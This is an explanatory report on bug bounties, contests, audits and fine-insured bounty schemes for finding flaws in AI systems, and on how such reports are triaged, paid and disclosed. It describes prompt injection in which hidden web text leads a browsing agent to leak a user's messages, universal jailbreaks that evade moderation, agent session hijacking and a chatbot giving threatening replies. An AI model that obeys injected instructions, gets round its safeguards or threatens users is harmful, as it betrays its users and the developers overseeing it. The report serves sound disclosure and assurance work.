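# Markets for Finding Risks and Vulnerabilities in AI Systems, and Their Role in AI Assurance

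## What is traded when outsiders are paid to find AI flaws

In a market for AI flaws, people outside an AI company earn money by finding weaknesses in its systems. The best-known form is the bug bounty, a standing offer to pay outsiders for each valid security vulnerability they report. Software companies ran bounties long before chatbots existed, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now run them for some of their AI products. In March 2026 OpenAI added a safety bounty, open to the public, that pays for reports of harmful or unsafe AI behavior, whether or not a security engineer would call it a vulnerability. Other designs include prize contests, contracted audits and private inspectors working under government license.

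The finder sells a description of the flaw that is detailed enough for the developer to reproduce it. In most programs the finder is also paid to keep the flaw secret, for a few months or indefinitely. This kind of information is hard to sell because the developer cannot judge a report without reading it, and once its staff have read it, they already have what the finder is selling. So the finder submits the report first and relies on the developer's published rules, and its wish to keep a good reputation among researchers, to get paid.

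### Flaws, vulnerabilities, hazards and incidents

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a shared reporting form, uses "flaw" as the broadest term, covering any condition or behavior of an AI system that makes it possible to breach a safety, security or other policy, written or unwritten. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) gives an example with no attacker, in which a vendor claims that its model is free of demographic bias and an independent auditor confirms this, but the model later turns out to be biased against a group the auditor never examined.

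A vulnerability is a flaw that someone could exploit to cause harm. The standard AI example is prompt injection, in which hackers hide malicious instructions in websites, documents or emails (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*). An AI agent that reads these instructions may obey the attacker instead of its user.

A hazard is a set of conditions that may lead to harm. Safety engineers use the word where security engineers would say vulnerability. An agent that can delete a company's files and occasionally misreads instructions is a hazard even if nobody means the company harm. An incident is a real event in which an AI system caused harm, loss or a policy violation. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) mentions that Russian cybercriminals have already used jailbreaks, which are techniques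 for getting around a model's safeguards, in their attacks.

How a flaw is defined affects who gets paid. The main public catalogue of software vulnerabilities covers weaknesses that damage a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, and Cattell and colleagues point out that many reports of bias do not fit that description. They define a flaw as behavior outside the model's stated intent and scope. This gives the developer some control, because outsiders have little to measure the model against if the company writes down little about its intent. The wording in *FLARE-AI* also covers breaches of unwritten policy, which is fairer to reporters but probably harder to adjudicate.

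### One report from start to finish

Suppose a researcher suspects that hidden text on a web page can make OpenAI's browsing agent send a user's private messages to a stranger. The researcher would first check the program's scope, which lists the systems and kinds of flaw for which it accepts or pays for reports. The safety bounty that OpenAI (2026) announced covers this attack if it works at least 50% of the time, but doesn't cover a jailbreak that makes the model use rude language.

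The rules also limit how researchers search. A model for such rules is *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), a guide from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and four partner bodies in the United States, Japan, the Netherlands and Britain. It recommends that researchers exploit a weakness only as far as needed to confirm it, and suggests forbidding them to copy or delete data or introduce malware. In exchange, the company should offer safe harbor, a promise not to punish people who test a system in good faith and within the rules. Our researcher would therefore attack a test account filled with dummy messages.

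According to the same guide, an ideal report contains a minimal proof of concept, a write-up and an assessment of the impact. Reports on AI systems need more detail. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they must know the model, its version, the route of access (a website, an API or another company's product) and the user's location. But in a survey of 12 reporting systems, most of the forms had a field only for the model's name or left the other details to free text.

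Next comes triage, which means checking, ranking and routing incoming reports. CISA suggests acknowledging a report within a set time, such as two to three business days. OpenAI's safety and security teams both triage submissions to the safety bounty and can move a report from one program to the other. Staff then try to reproduce the attack, which often fails for mundane reasons. *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, from CERT/CC, the coordination center at Carnegie Mellon University that has handled vulnerability reports since 1988, warns that some reports leave out too much to reproduce and others describe problems the vendor already knows about.

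That last possibility calls for a duplicate check. According to CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program*, CISA compares each new report it receives with those on file. OpenAI's security bounty rules promise credit only to the first person to report a unique vulnerability that leads to a change in code or configuration. A finder may earn nothing for two weeks of work because a stranger reported the same attack the day before, and has no way of knowing this in advance.

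If a report is accepted, the developer sets the reward. OpenAI starts with a standard severity scale kept by Bugcrowd, the platform that hosts its bounties. It may then change the rating and the reward at its sole discretion, but it explains any downgrade to the researcher. Rewards can be modest. A few days after the safety bounty opened, DIGIT found two rewarded reports with an average payout of $500.

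The developer then repairs the system. CISA advises developers to let the researcher test the repair, and to look for other weaknesses of the same class during the repair. The last step is disclosure. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the affected companies first and the public only after an agreed time or a fix. The waiting period, or embargo, is risky because attackers may discover the same weakness independently, and each additional person who knows about it might leak it. OpenAI publishes an entry for each confirmed vulnerability that receives a number in the public catalogue, and names the reporter on request.

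### Who gains and who loses

The finder receives money and public credit but risks unpaid work and sometimes legal trouble. The finder may also give up the right to speak about the flaw. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that the OpenAI and Anthropic bounties for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons require a non-disclosure agreement, and that Anthropic's agreement covers even flaws the company has already resolved. Both find and report jailbreaks themselves, so they have a stake in this argument, but the contract terms they quote are clear enough.

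The developer gets a warning before an attacker strikes, and help from people with skills its own staff may lack. In exchange, it pays rewards and spends staff time handling reports. In a joint post covered by Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute warned that the overheads of triage could be significant. A report is also a written record that the company knew of a danger, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that fear of lawsuits gives developers a reason not to acknowledge such reports.

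Platforms such as Bugcrowd and HackerOne handle incoming reports for a fee. The developer pays that fee, so the platform may have a reason to favor the developer when a finder disputes how severe a flaw is. Other companies whose models share the flaw benefit only if somebody tells them. Users benefit from the repair, but during the embargo they keep using the product without knowing about the flaw. The usual defense of the embargo is that warning the public before a fix exists helps attackers more than it helps users.

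Attackers lose when a flaw disappears, and they also compete with legitimate buyers to purchase flaws. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic has argued that without legitimate, well-paid channels, a malicious researcher may prefer to sell a jailbreak on a black market.

### Four ways to pay

A bounty is one way to pay outsiders to find flaws in AI systems. The arrangements for doing this differ mainly in what triggers payment, and so in who pays for a search that finds no flaws.

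| Way of paying | What earns the money | Who bears the cost of an empty search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Per flaw | Each valid report, usually from its first finder | The finder |
| By prize | Meeting a stated challenge before a deadline | The contestants |
| By contract | Agreed work, whatever it turns up | The client, usually the developer |
| By government license | Oversight that the law requires companies to buy | The regulated company |

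Google pays outsiders for each flaw they find. It had paid them more than $430,000 for flaws in AI products before it opened a dedicated AI program with rewards of up to $20,000, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. A prize suits a buyer with one precise question. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak, meaning one method that makes a model break its safety rules across many requests. The winning prompt had to get answers to all five of OpenAI's biological safety questions, from a clean chat and without setting off moderation. OpenAI took applications from April 23 to June 22, 2026, and could give smaller awards for partial success.

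Under a contract, the developer hires an assurer, an outside body that examines a system or company and reports on it. The assurer is paid even if it finds nothing, so it can check dull things thoroughly. It can also get access that no developer would give to an anonymous crowd. The clearest example of the value of such access comes from the UK AI Security Institute, which is a government body, not a hired firm. When it tested the safeguards of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI let it use versions with no trained reluctance to help with harmful requests and read the safety monitor's reasoning. The institute found more than a dozen vulnerabilities, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. The drawback of a contract is that the developer chooses and pays its own examiner.

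Licensing is meant to address that drawback. In a regulatory market, the government sets the outcomes it wants, licenses private bodies to pursue them, and requires AI companies to buy oversight from one of these bodies. The licensees compete for clients but can lose their licenses for poor work. The main dispute about the design is whether this threat would be strong enough to stop them from competing on leniency.

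### How an AI flaw differs from a software bug

All of these arrangements need someone to decide whether a report is valid. In conventional software, this is often simple. For example, a researcher sends an input, the program returns data it should have protected, and anyone can repeat the demonstration. Cattell and colleagues argue that AI models lack such a clear line between an exploited and an unexploited state.

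A model's output varies from run to run. People expect a spam filter to make mistakes, so a report of one missed email is nearly worthless, and even thousands of missed emails may only call for fresh training data. A repeatable way to get past the filter is more valuable. Other outputs are unacceptable to a developer even once. OpenAI's 50% rule replaces this case-by-case judgment with a requirement that an attack succeed at least half the time. If an attack's true success rate is 50% and the company tries it ten times, it will fall short about 38% of the time by chance. An attack that works one time in ten doesn't meet the threshold, but an attacker who puts it on a page that 1,000 agents read would still hijack about 100 of them.

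Harm is also a matter of judgment. Cattell and colleagues give the example of Facebook's moderation system, in which models and human reviewers apply a long rulebook to billions of people. An outsider can collect a set of wrong decisions that looks damning but reveals no real fault. The company can also reject a sound report by saying that its error rates are within normal limits, which nobody outside can check. Jailbreaks are similarly hard to judge because, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, a finding that one developer places in its top severity class may hardly interest another.

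Repairs may be partial. A software engineer can usually correct the faulty lines, but a model may need retraining or an extra filter, and neither guarantees that a reworded attack will fail. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), a post about its AI browser, addresses this problem, and Gizmodo quotes the company's view that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Some repairs are still quick. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation combined ordinary security flaws with agent hijacking to take over ChatGPT Agent sessions in about half of its attempts, and OpenAI deployed fixes within one business day. The attack may have been easy to fix because part of it relied on conventional software.

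One flaw may affect many companies' models. When several ordinary software products share a flawed component, people can work out whom to warn from a list of the products that contain it. A jailbreak can also carry over between models built by rival firms, but there is no such list to consult. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) proposes coordination centers that would forward reports by subscription, so that Meta, for instance, would receive every report tagged with the name of one of its models. For now, the finder usually has to forward reports, and Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass them on to competitors.

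At a 2024 workshop covered in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Bugcrowd's founder, Casey Ellis, argued that finding AI vulnerabilities is very similar to finding software vulnerabilities. Lauren McIlvenny of Carnegie Mellon said that ordinary secure development would have prevented about half of the vulnerabilities she had seen in AI systems. Both seem right about the software around a model but are less convincing about the model's own behavior, which is the subject of most disputes over validity and severity.

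### From a list of flaws to assurance

AI assurance means measuring, evaluating and communicating whether an AI system can be trusted to meet stated criteria, a definition close to the one in the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025). Its customers want justified confidence in a system, but a bounty gives them a list of things that were wrong with it. Every design for paying outsiders has this gap between what customers want and what they receive.

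The GPT-5.5 contest, which reserved its full prize for the first universal jailbreak, illustrates the gap. Research by a co-author of *AI Jailbreak Disclosure* found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple public techniques. A developer that pays for one jailbreak and blocks it has improved its system, but may still be vulnerable to most of the others. The UK AI Security Institute also found that every system it tested could still be bypassed in some way, according to UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025).

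An empty list of reports is also hard to interpret. If an assurer randomly sampled 3,000 real user requests and saw no failures, it could say with 95% confidence that fewer than about one request in 1,000 fails. Bounty hunters instead look where they expect to find flaws and where the pay justifies the effort, so a lack of reports from them does not support such an estimate. A month without reports may mean that the system is sound or that the reward was too low to attract skilled people. To tell which, an assurer would need to know how many people searched, for how long, with what access and on which version of the model, none of which is included in a count of paid reports.

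## Proposals to reward people for each AI risk they find

The idea of paying outsiders to find flaws in AI systems appeared in 2018 as a few questions in an appendix to *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a report on how criminals, terrorists and governments might abuse AI. The report asked whether software bounties would extend to attacks that work only on AI systems, and who could pay when a vendor was unwilling or unable to, for example because a university or an open-source project had built the software. It named governments, non-profit organizations and philanthropists as candidates. It also asked what would count as a patch for an AI system, and whether people should presume such systems are vulnerable, in which case private warnings to the developer might be unnecessary.

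In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), Miles Brundage and 58 co-authors recommended that AI developers pilot "bias and safety bounties" so that outsiders could check what companies say about their systems. If a developer claims that its model copes well with unfamiliar data, for example, a bounty gives outsiders a reason to try to disprove the claim. At the time, it was mainly journalists and civil society groups who exposed bias in deployed systems. Some of that bias took serious research to find, such as the racial bias that Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found in an algorithm affecting millions of patients.

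Brundage and colleagues left most of the practical questions open, including how to price flaws of different severity, how to judge submissions and how soon to publish them. They departed from software practice by suggesting that a developer might pay for a flaw it cannot fix, because users benefit from accurate documentation of a system's limits. They also doubted that there were enough bounty hunters to provide strong assurance. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (Avin, Belfield and colleagues, 2021), published in *Science*, repeated the proposal and added that developers who offer bounties still need to look for flaws themselves before release.

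### Bounties for algorithmic harms

By then a few companies had tried similar programs. Twitter offered rewards in July 2021 for evidence of bias in its image-cropping algorithm, and Rockstar Games offered them for errors in the algorithm it uses to flag cheating players. The Algorithmic Justice League, a group that studies and campaigns against harms from AI, examined such programs in *Bug Bounties for Algorithmic Harms?* (January 2022), by Josh Kenway and four colleagues. They interviewed bounty practitioners, reviewed the literature and studied past and present approaches to vulnerability disclosure, according to AIhub's *Bug bounties for algorithmic harms?* (2022). No clear best practices had emerged.

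Kenway and colleagues emphasized that companies need "digestive systems" to assess, rank and act on the reports they receive. Most large software companies have a security team that does this for bugs. But a company may have nobody responsible for handling reports of racial bias, in which case paying for more of them won't help.

The study also examined who does the searching. Programs that reward only technical skill may shut out community advocates, who often know more about the people an algorithm affects. Many finders also receive little or nothing for their work. *Report Launch*, which announced Data & Society's study *Bounty Everything*, is harsher, describing an industry that "relies on vulnerable workers to fix vulnerable systems". In *Neither Band-Aids nor Silver Bullets*, Kenway's co-authors François and Costanza-Chock (2022) were more hopeful and thought security programs could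 learn from the people who study algorithmic harms.

### Levermore's three designs

Patrick Levermore's report for the think tank Rethink Priorities contains the most detailed proposals. Levermore wrote it in the first half of 2023, after interviewing 11 people, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and the bounty platform HackerOne. The report deals mainly with catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, and recommends three kinds of program.

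In a threshold bounty, an independent evaluator or a government publishes a list of dangerous capabilities that nobody has yet demonstrated in existing models. Anyone may then try to make a publicly available model display one of them. Levermore preferred ARC Evals, the evaluation group now called METR, as the organizer, possibly working with a bounty platform. Prizes would rise with the difficulty of the task and the value of the information. Near misses would earn smaller prizes, because they help identify people with a talent for the work.

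In a judged contest, a developer invites the public to make its model do things it was trained not to do, such as writing code to hack a website. A panel picks the winners using broad criteria. OpenAI tried a light version in 2022 with its ChatGPT Feedback Contest, which drew 1,500 entries, but one researcher thought OpenAI's researchers learned nothing of value from it. Adam Gleave, who runs the research organization FAR AI, suggested a variant to Levermore in which a finder first proposes a class of flaw to look for. The organizer then sets a price for a successful demonstration, so the finder knows the potential payment before starting.

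A vetted test would give about 20 people access to a developer's private systems for a week. The organizer would choose them through skills tests and background checks, and they would sign a non-disclosure agreement. They might be able to do things ordinary users can't, such as retrain the model or see its internal activations. The test could take place before the model's release, while the developer can still change its plans.

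| | Threshold bounty | Judged contest | Vetted test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who sets the criteria | Independent evaluator or government | Developer | Developer and outside organizer |
| Who judges | Organizer, against published thresholds | Expert panel chosen by the developer or an outside body | Panel of judges |
| Access | Open to all, through public interfaces | Open to all, through public interfaces | By invitation, with extra tools or information |
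| Disclosure | Coordinated; organizer publishes whatever is safe | Coordinated; developer publishes examples without dangerous details | Coordinated or none |
| Reward | $1,000 to $1 million | $100 to $10,000 | Up to $100,000, plus expenses |
| Estimated cost of a trial | $500,000 | $50,000 | $260,000 |

Levermore ranked the threshold bounty first. Its precise criteria let the organizer offer large prizes without paying for many minor findings. Organizers of earlier AI prizes had also told him that skilled people invest more time when they know exactly what will win. If an outside organization runs the program, the developer does not decide whether its own product has failed. An outsider may also have more reason to run it, because the public receives much of the benefit of safer AI while the developer bears the cost and embarrassment.

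Someone still has to write the thresholds, and badly written ones could attract few people or reward the wrong findings. An uninvited bounty might also damage relations with the developer, which could ban participants from its service. Levermore therefore recommended first asking the developer for its cooperation and a safe harbor policy, and going ahead alone only if the developer refuses for reasons other than legitimate safety concerns.

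The cost estimates are rough. The $500,000 for a threshold bounty is the expected total of all prizes and assumes that nobody wins the top one. A single $1 million award would cost twice that. The vetted test would need $200,000 for prizes and $60,000 for travel, lodging and other expenses. Levermore estimated that it would take four months of staff time, but the tasks he listed add up to six. None of the estimates includes the cost of fixing what participants find, which is the problem Kenway and colleagues had identified.

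Levermore also argued that bounties are a cheap way to discover talented testers, since HackerOne paid about $50 in prizes per registered user. But fewer than 1% of HackerOne accounts have ever earned a cash prize, so most users probably did little testing. The better evidence is that 22 people had each earned more than $1 million. A market like this can support a small number of specialists, which may be enough if they are the ones who find the serious flaws.

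### More capable models and harmful knowledge

Levermore supported trials of bounties but did not yet support running them regularly on models more powerful than those of 2023, partly because the tests themselves could cause harm. ARC Evals used a virtual environment when it examined whether GPT-4 could copy itself, but a finder working alone might be less careful, and might send phishing emails to real people or let a model copy itself across the internet. Levermore compared this to gain-of-function research, in which biologists make a pathogen more dangerous in order to study it. He also expected bounties to become less useful for finding talent over time.

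He recommended that organizers review the danger every year, including how much access finders can safely have, and stop if the risk is too high. He thought it possible but unlikely that the risk would become that high, though it may have moved closer to that level since. According to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Anthropic delayed the public release of Claude Mythos after internal tests of its ability to carry out cyberattacks. Offering strangers a prize for the most dangerous thing they can make such a model do seems unwise, but a vetted test in a closed environment would still be possible.

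Finders could also spread harmful knowledge. Hjalmar Wijk of ARC Evals told Levermore he was concerned that finders might share techniques that others would then use, and thought the problem deserved more serious study. Alex Rice, HackerOne's chief technology officer, replied that well-resourced attackers will find a dangerous use of a model anyway, so a bounty mainly raises the chance that well-intentioned people find it first. Rice's company sells bounties, but his argument is good when the developer can act on the report.

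Rice's argument is weaker when the developer has no reliable fix, as often happens with a model's behavior. Rice also assumes an attacker with plenty of resources. The public might worry more about a less capable attacker who could never have found the method but could copy it from a published report. For the most serious findings, Levermore proposed shutting off access to the model until the developer has dealt with the flaw. This is expensive, but it lets the developer act on the warning before a fix exists.

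### Payment in exchange for silence

Jonathan Leitschuh found a flaw in the Zoom video-calling program that affected millions of Mac users. Zoom offered him a bounty through Bugcrowd on condition that he sign a non-disclosure agreement. He declined the money, gave Zoom 90 days to fix the flaw, and published his findings when it failed to do so. Zoom fixed the flaw after the bad publicity. If he had accepted the bounty, users might have waited much longer for the fix.

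The Algorithmic Justice League found that bounty programs typically give the target company the right to keep findings private, and that platforms tend to take the company's side when someone wants to publish. Its study therefore recommended guaranteeing some form of public disclosure.

AI developers may have even more to gain from keeping flaws private, because so many people have been publishing them for free. Akash Wasil, whom Levermore consulted, gave the example of Sydney, an early persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Users posted its threatening and erratic replies online. Wasil argued that the posts did very little harm and led policymakers to ask AI safety researchers about longer-term dangers. If a bounty had required those users to report privately, the public might have seen far fewer of the replies.

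Levermore replied that bounties are still more likely to lead to disclosure than the main alternatives. An auditor or a hired team works under contract and usually has personal ties to the developer, while some members of a large anonymous crowd will always disclose what they know. That seems right about open contests, but it gives little reassurance about private bounties with strict contracts. Levermore wanted organizers to announce a disclosure policy in advance, publish submissions by default and explain publicly why they withheld any. OpenAI had not released the entries to its 2022 contest when he wrote.

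*Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023), a report on a workshop about attacks on AI, notes that the usual argument for an embargo fails when no patch is possible. One participant wanted developers to tell users about inherent vulnerabilities so that they can take precautions. A company could do this for most flaws without publishing a working attack. Publishing a full method for getting weapons instructions from a model, however, would help attackers immediately and give ordinary users little they could act on. That justifies withholding the method, but not an agreement that stops a finder from saying that the safeguard failed.

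Bounties can also distort what people work on. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* warned that a badly specified bounty could draw talented people into unproductive work. The ChatGPT contest had a mild version of this problem, since the entries mostly added examples of known kinds of failure. One researcher told Levermore that future contests should ask for a set of examples that point to one specific fault in the system. This would make submitting hundreds of odd outputs less profitable, but it would also require more unpaid work from finders. Developers may also be tempted to substitute a bounty for careful testing before release, because a bounty is cheaper. Rice told Levermore that too many organizations hope bounties will be a complete solution, when they work better as a late layer of defense.

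### What companies have adopted

Developers, including Microsoft, have adopted the basic recommendation of 2020. OpenAI runs its safety bounty on the same platform as its security bounty, as Levermore had advised companies to do. Bias has received less attention, even though it came first in the name of the original proposal. Longpre and colleagues found that many programs concentrate on traditional security vulnerabilities and exclude bias, fairness and misinformation.

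Companies have also adopted parts of the vetted test. OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounties for biological risks require non-disclosure agreements and, according to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, accept only people with relevant experience. The bounties' fixed questions give finders the precise target that Levermore wanted, but the developer chooses the questions and judges the answers. OpenAI's program also tested a finished product, GPT-5.5 in the Codex Desktop app, so the program came too late to influence the release decision.

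No developer in that survey pays large prizes for crossing thresholds set by outsiders. The highest reward it lists is Anthropic's $35,000, less than 4% of Levermore's top prize. Publishing submissions by default is also uncommon, and the post criticizes OpenAI for not disclosing which safety reports it accepted or rejected, or why. Companies have mostly adopted the recommendations that let them control the criteria and what gets published.

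### Fine-insured bounties

A developer that would rather not know about a flaw can decline to offer a bounty. A fine-insured bounty system doesn't need a willing buyer, because fines on violators fund the bounties. The economist Robin Hanson proposed the system for ordinary crime in *Privately Enforced & Punished Crime*. The law would set a fine and a bounty for each offense and require everyone to hold enough insurance to pay the fines. Private bounty hunters would gather evidence at their own expense and take cases to court. A hunter who won a conviction would receive the bounty, and the offender's insurer would pay the fine.

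Hanson's follow-up, *Bounty Hunter Blackmail*, calculates the fine by dividing the harm from one more offense by the probability of catching the offender, then adding enforcement costs. If an offense does $10 million of harm and hunters catch one offender in four, the fine before enforcement costs is $40 million, and offenders pay an average of $10 million, equal to the harm. Insurers would become private regulators with their own money at stake, charging risky clients more, monitoring them, and refusing to cover the worst.

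*Fine insured bounties as AI deterrent*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies the idea to AI in what its author calls a "hare-brained scheme". In its example, Arkansas imposes a $1,000 fine on anyone who tries to advance AI and gives the money to whoever turned them in. Somebody is likely to notice an AI project because it needs many workers and a lot of specialized hardware. In *The Goal*, Extinction Bounties, a website that promotes the system, proposes far larger fines and would give the whole sum to the first person to expose the violation.

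The approach is best suited to dangers that a company knows about and hides. An employee who has seen a suppressed test result has valuable evidence, and can be rewarded for it even if the employer would not pay. The approach is less suited to undiscovered flaws, because a company that did not know about a jailbreak may not have broken any law. Legislators could address this by making it an offense to release a model that fails a published safety threshold. Anyone who showed that a model had failed could then claim part of the fine, much as in Levermore's threshold bounty, except that the developer would pay.

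Either version needs a clear definition of the offense. Extinction Bounties suggests that existing models are generally acceptable, that training a more powerful one is probably not, and that the exact rule should stay "a little fuzzy". An insurer could hardly set a premium under such a rule, and a bounty hunter could not tell which evidence to gather. The fine also deters only to the extent that someone can pay it. No insurer could cover the extinction of humanity, so for the worst outcomes the system has to punish dangerous conduct before any harm occurs.

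### Hush money, waiting and false accusations

Hanson saw that insurers in his system might pay hunters to stay silent. Suppose the bounty in the example above is $10 million. A hunter with proof can earn that amount in court, while the insurer stands to lose $40 million. If the insurer secretly pays the hunter $25 million to drop the case, both are $15 million better off and the offense goes unpunished. *Bounty Hunter Blackmail* explains that such deals face obstacles, since another hunter may find the same evidence and the first can always come back for more money. Hanson would still ban these deals and most contact between hunters and insurers.

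Under the ban, a hunter who sees an offense coming can no longer sell the insurer a warning, and may earn more by waiting for the offense and then claiming the bounty. Hanson would accept this and rely on insurers to prevent offenses by monitoring their clients. That may be tolerable for theft, but for an AI release that could do irreversible harm, most of the value lies in the early warning, so paying people only after the offense is a serious weakness.

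A bounty that grows over time makes waiting even more attractive. Hanson suggested one so that easy cases would cost little while hard ones still attracted hunters. Competition discourages waiting, because another hunter may claim the bounty first. But perhaps only five people inside an AI company know about a hidden test result, and each may feel safe waiting.

Giving the finder the entire fine, as Extinction Bounties proposes, would make hush money unprofitable. In the example, the hunter could then earn $40 million in court, and the insurer would have no reason to offer more. But the company could have a friend report it first and hand the money back. The LessWrong post points out a version of this loophole, in which people who turn themselves in would just be paying themselves. Hanson addresses it by paying no bounty when offenders promptly confess, but that does not stop a secret arrangement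 with a friend.

Large rewards also attract false accusations. Extinction Bounties' *The Catches* lists these among the system's main problems, along with collusion and deterring innovation. One remedy, from Hanson's *Designing Crime Bounties*, is to make hunters who bring weak cases pay the court costs. This would discourage invented claims, but also honest employees who have seen something alarming and cannot copy the files as evidence. The same post considers giving one hunter a temporary exclusive right to pursue a case, to prevent duplicated work.

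Supporters and critics agree that the system would spread distrust inside companies. Extinction Bounties counts this as a benefit, under the heading "No One to Trust", because it makes secrets harder to keep. But safety work depends on people telling their colleagues about mistakes and odd results. If any colleague could collect a large reward by reporting an ambiguous test, engineers would probably run fewer tests and write less down. Defining the offense narrowly, such as concealing a result that the law requires a company to report, would reduce this danger, while a general fine on "unsafe AI" would increase it.

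### A bill to pay for tips about chip smuggling

The US Congress has considered a milder version of fine-funded rewards for a related problem, the smuggling of AI chips. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the fines collected because of their information and protect them from retaliation, according to the Office of Senator Warner (2026). By June 2026 it had passed the Senate and was pending in the House, as whistleblower.law's *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act Would Close a Critical Whistleblower Gap* (2026) reported. The government would investigate and impose the penalties, so finders would not have to prosecute anyone.

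There is some evidence that such rewards work. The bill is modeled on the US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower program, which, according to IAPS's *Issue Brief*, has helped generate more than $6 billion in penalties over a decade. Some of those cases would presumably have come to light anyway. Lawfare gives an example of why late detection matters. The research firm TechInsights discovered that a Huawei AI chip appeared to come from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. TSMC then reported the violation to US authorities, but millions of chips had already shipped.

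The bill would not remove the incentives that worried Hanson. A smuggler facing a $10 million fine could offer an insider more than the $1 million to $3 million that the government would pay, and an insider who expects the fine to grow has a reason to delay reporting. Weak tips are also a problem for the bill's model. *AI and the SEC Whistleblower Program*, on Bruce Schneier's security blog, points out that sending a frivolous tip has no downside for the sender but takes up the agency's time, and warns that AI could greatly increase the number of tips.

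## Economic models of vulnerability markets

Economists have built several models of how a market for flaws can work even though a buyer has to see a flaw before judging its value. Almost all of these models were written for ordinary software, so their results apply to AI only where their assumptions hold for AI too.

### Selling a secret without giving it away

*The Legitimate Vulnerability Market* (Miller, 2007) explains why it is hard for a seller to prove that a vulnerability is real without giving it away. The buyer can't be sure that a demonstration on the seller's own computer wasn't rigged, but if the seller breaks into the buyer's computer instead, the buyer can record the attack and learn the method. Even a description may reveal too much. For example, if the seller mentions that a flaw affects every version of a program after 3.21a, the buyer knows to look at what changed at that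 point.

Charlie Miller, who had worked for the US National Security Agency for five years, twice tried to sell software vulnerabilities. A government organization agreed to pay $80,000 for his attack on a common Linux program if it worked on a particular version of Linux. He handed over the attack, grew nervous as the buyer spent more than two weeks testing it, and settled for $50,000. Later he helped an acquaintance try to sell a flaw in Microsoft PowerPoint. They had agreed on a price of $12,000 with a security company when they learned that Microsoft had patched the flaw, 24 days after its discovery. Miller never knew what price to ask. The figures he could find suggested that a flaw in Internet Explorer might be worth anything from $5,000 to $250,000.

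Finders of AI flaws may be in a weaker position than Miller. People usually create a chatbot jailbreak by typing it into the developer's own servers, which may log it. The developer may therefore have the jailbreak before the sale begins, although its staff would have to notice it among millions of other conversations.

A posted reward removes part of the difficulty of selling a vulnerability. The developer announces prices and rules before anyone reports, so the finder doesn't have to look for a buyer and haggle while the secret loses value. The developer also makes the same promise to every potential finder, so if it cheats one, others may withhold their reports. Disputes tend to be about the size of the payment, which the developer still decides.

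Ozment (2004), in *Bug Auctions*, proposed a posted reward that rises until someone claims it and then resets to its minimum. If the reward starts at $1,000, rises by $500 a week, and goes unclaimed for 20 weeks, it reaches $11,000. This suggests that no participant both knows of a flaw and is willing to sell it for less. An ordinary bounty does not provide this measure. The figure would mean little if few people knew about the offer, or if finders were waiting for a higher price.

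A trusted third party can hold the payment and check the vulnerability being sold. In Ozment's design, it would test each report, assess its value and decide whether it was new. Bounty platforms do some of this today, and *Navigating vulnerability markets and bug bounty programs* argues that they give both sides some assurance. Miller thought third parties were crucial because otherwise either the buyer or the seller must at some point trust the other completely.

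Reputation works best for people who trade often. A developer that has run a bounty for years has a record that finders can look up. But a finder may discover only one serious flaw in a year, and Miller noted that this leaves too few sales for a rating system like eBay's to work well. The buyer also has to trust the finder not to sell the flaw again, since the finder still knows about it after the sale.

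The finder can threaten to publish if the buyer doesn't pay. Miller called this "mutually assured destruction", because publishing makes the flaw worthless to both sides. A finder who signs a non-disclosure agreement before searching, as some AI bounties require, gives up this threat and has to rely more on the developer's goodwill.

### Brokers, and why they might leak

The economist Rainer Böhme was among the first to treat vulnerabilities as a traded good. In the abstract of his 2005 talk *Vulnerability markets*, he described information about vulnerabilities as very valuable but its market as "neither structured nor liquid". Because people were using the term "vulnerability market" for very different arrangements, Böhme's *A Comparison of Market Approaches to Software Vulnerability Disclosure* proposed separate names for them and criteria for comparing them.

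Miller listed five types of vulnerability market from Böhme's work: bug challenges (posted rewards), bug auctions, brokers, cyber-insurance and exploit derivatives. An exploit derivative is a contract that pays a fixed sum if a certain security event occurs. For example, one might pay $100 if someone publishes a universal jailbreak for a named model before June. If it trades at $30, traders put the chance at roughly 30%, which is closer to what a customer wants to know than a list of repaired flaws. Someone who finds a jailbreak could profit by buying contracts and then publishing it. Miller doubted that enough people would trade, and expected others to copy the purchases of well-known researchers. Another problem is that these contracts reward people for publishing dangerous AI flaws.

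Brokers such as iDefense and TippingPoint were already buying flaws and describing them to paying subscribers. According to Böhme, quoted on the blog Financial Cryptography (2006), a year's subscription cost more than ten times the reward for reporting a flaw.

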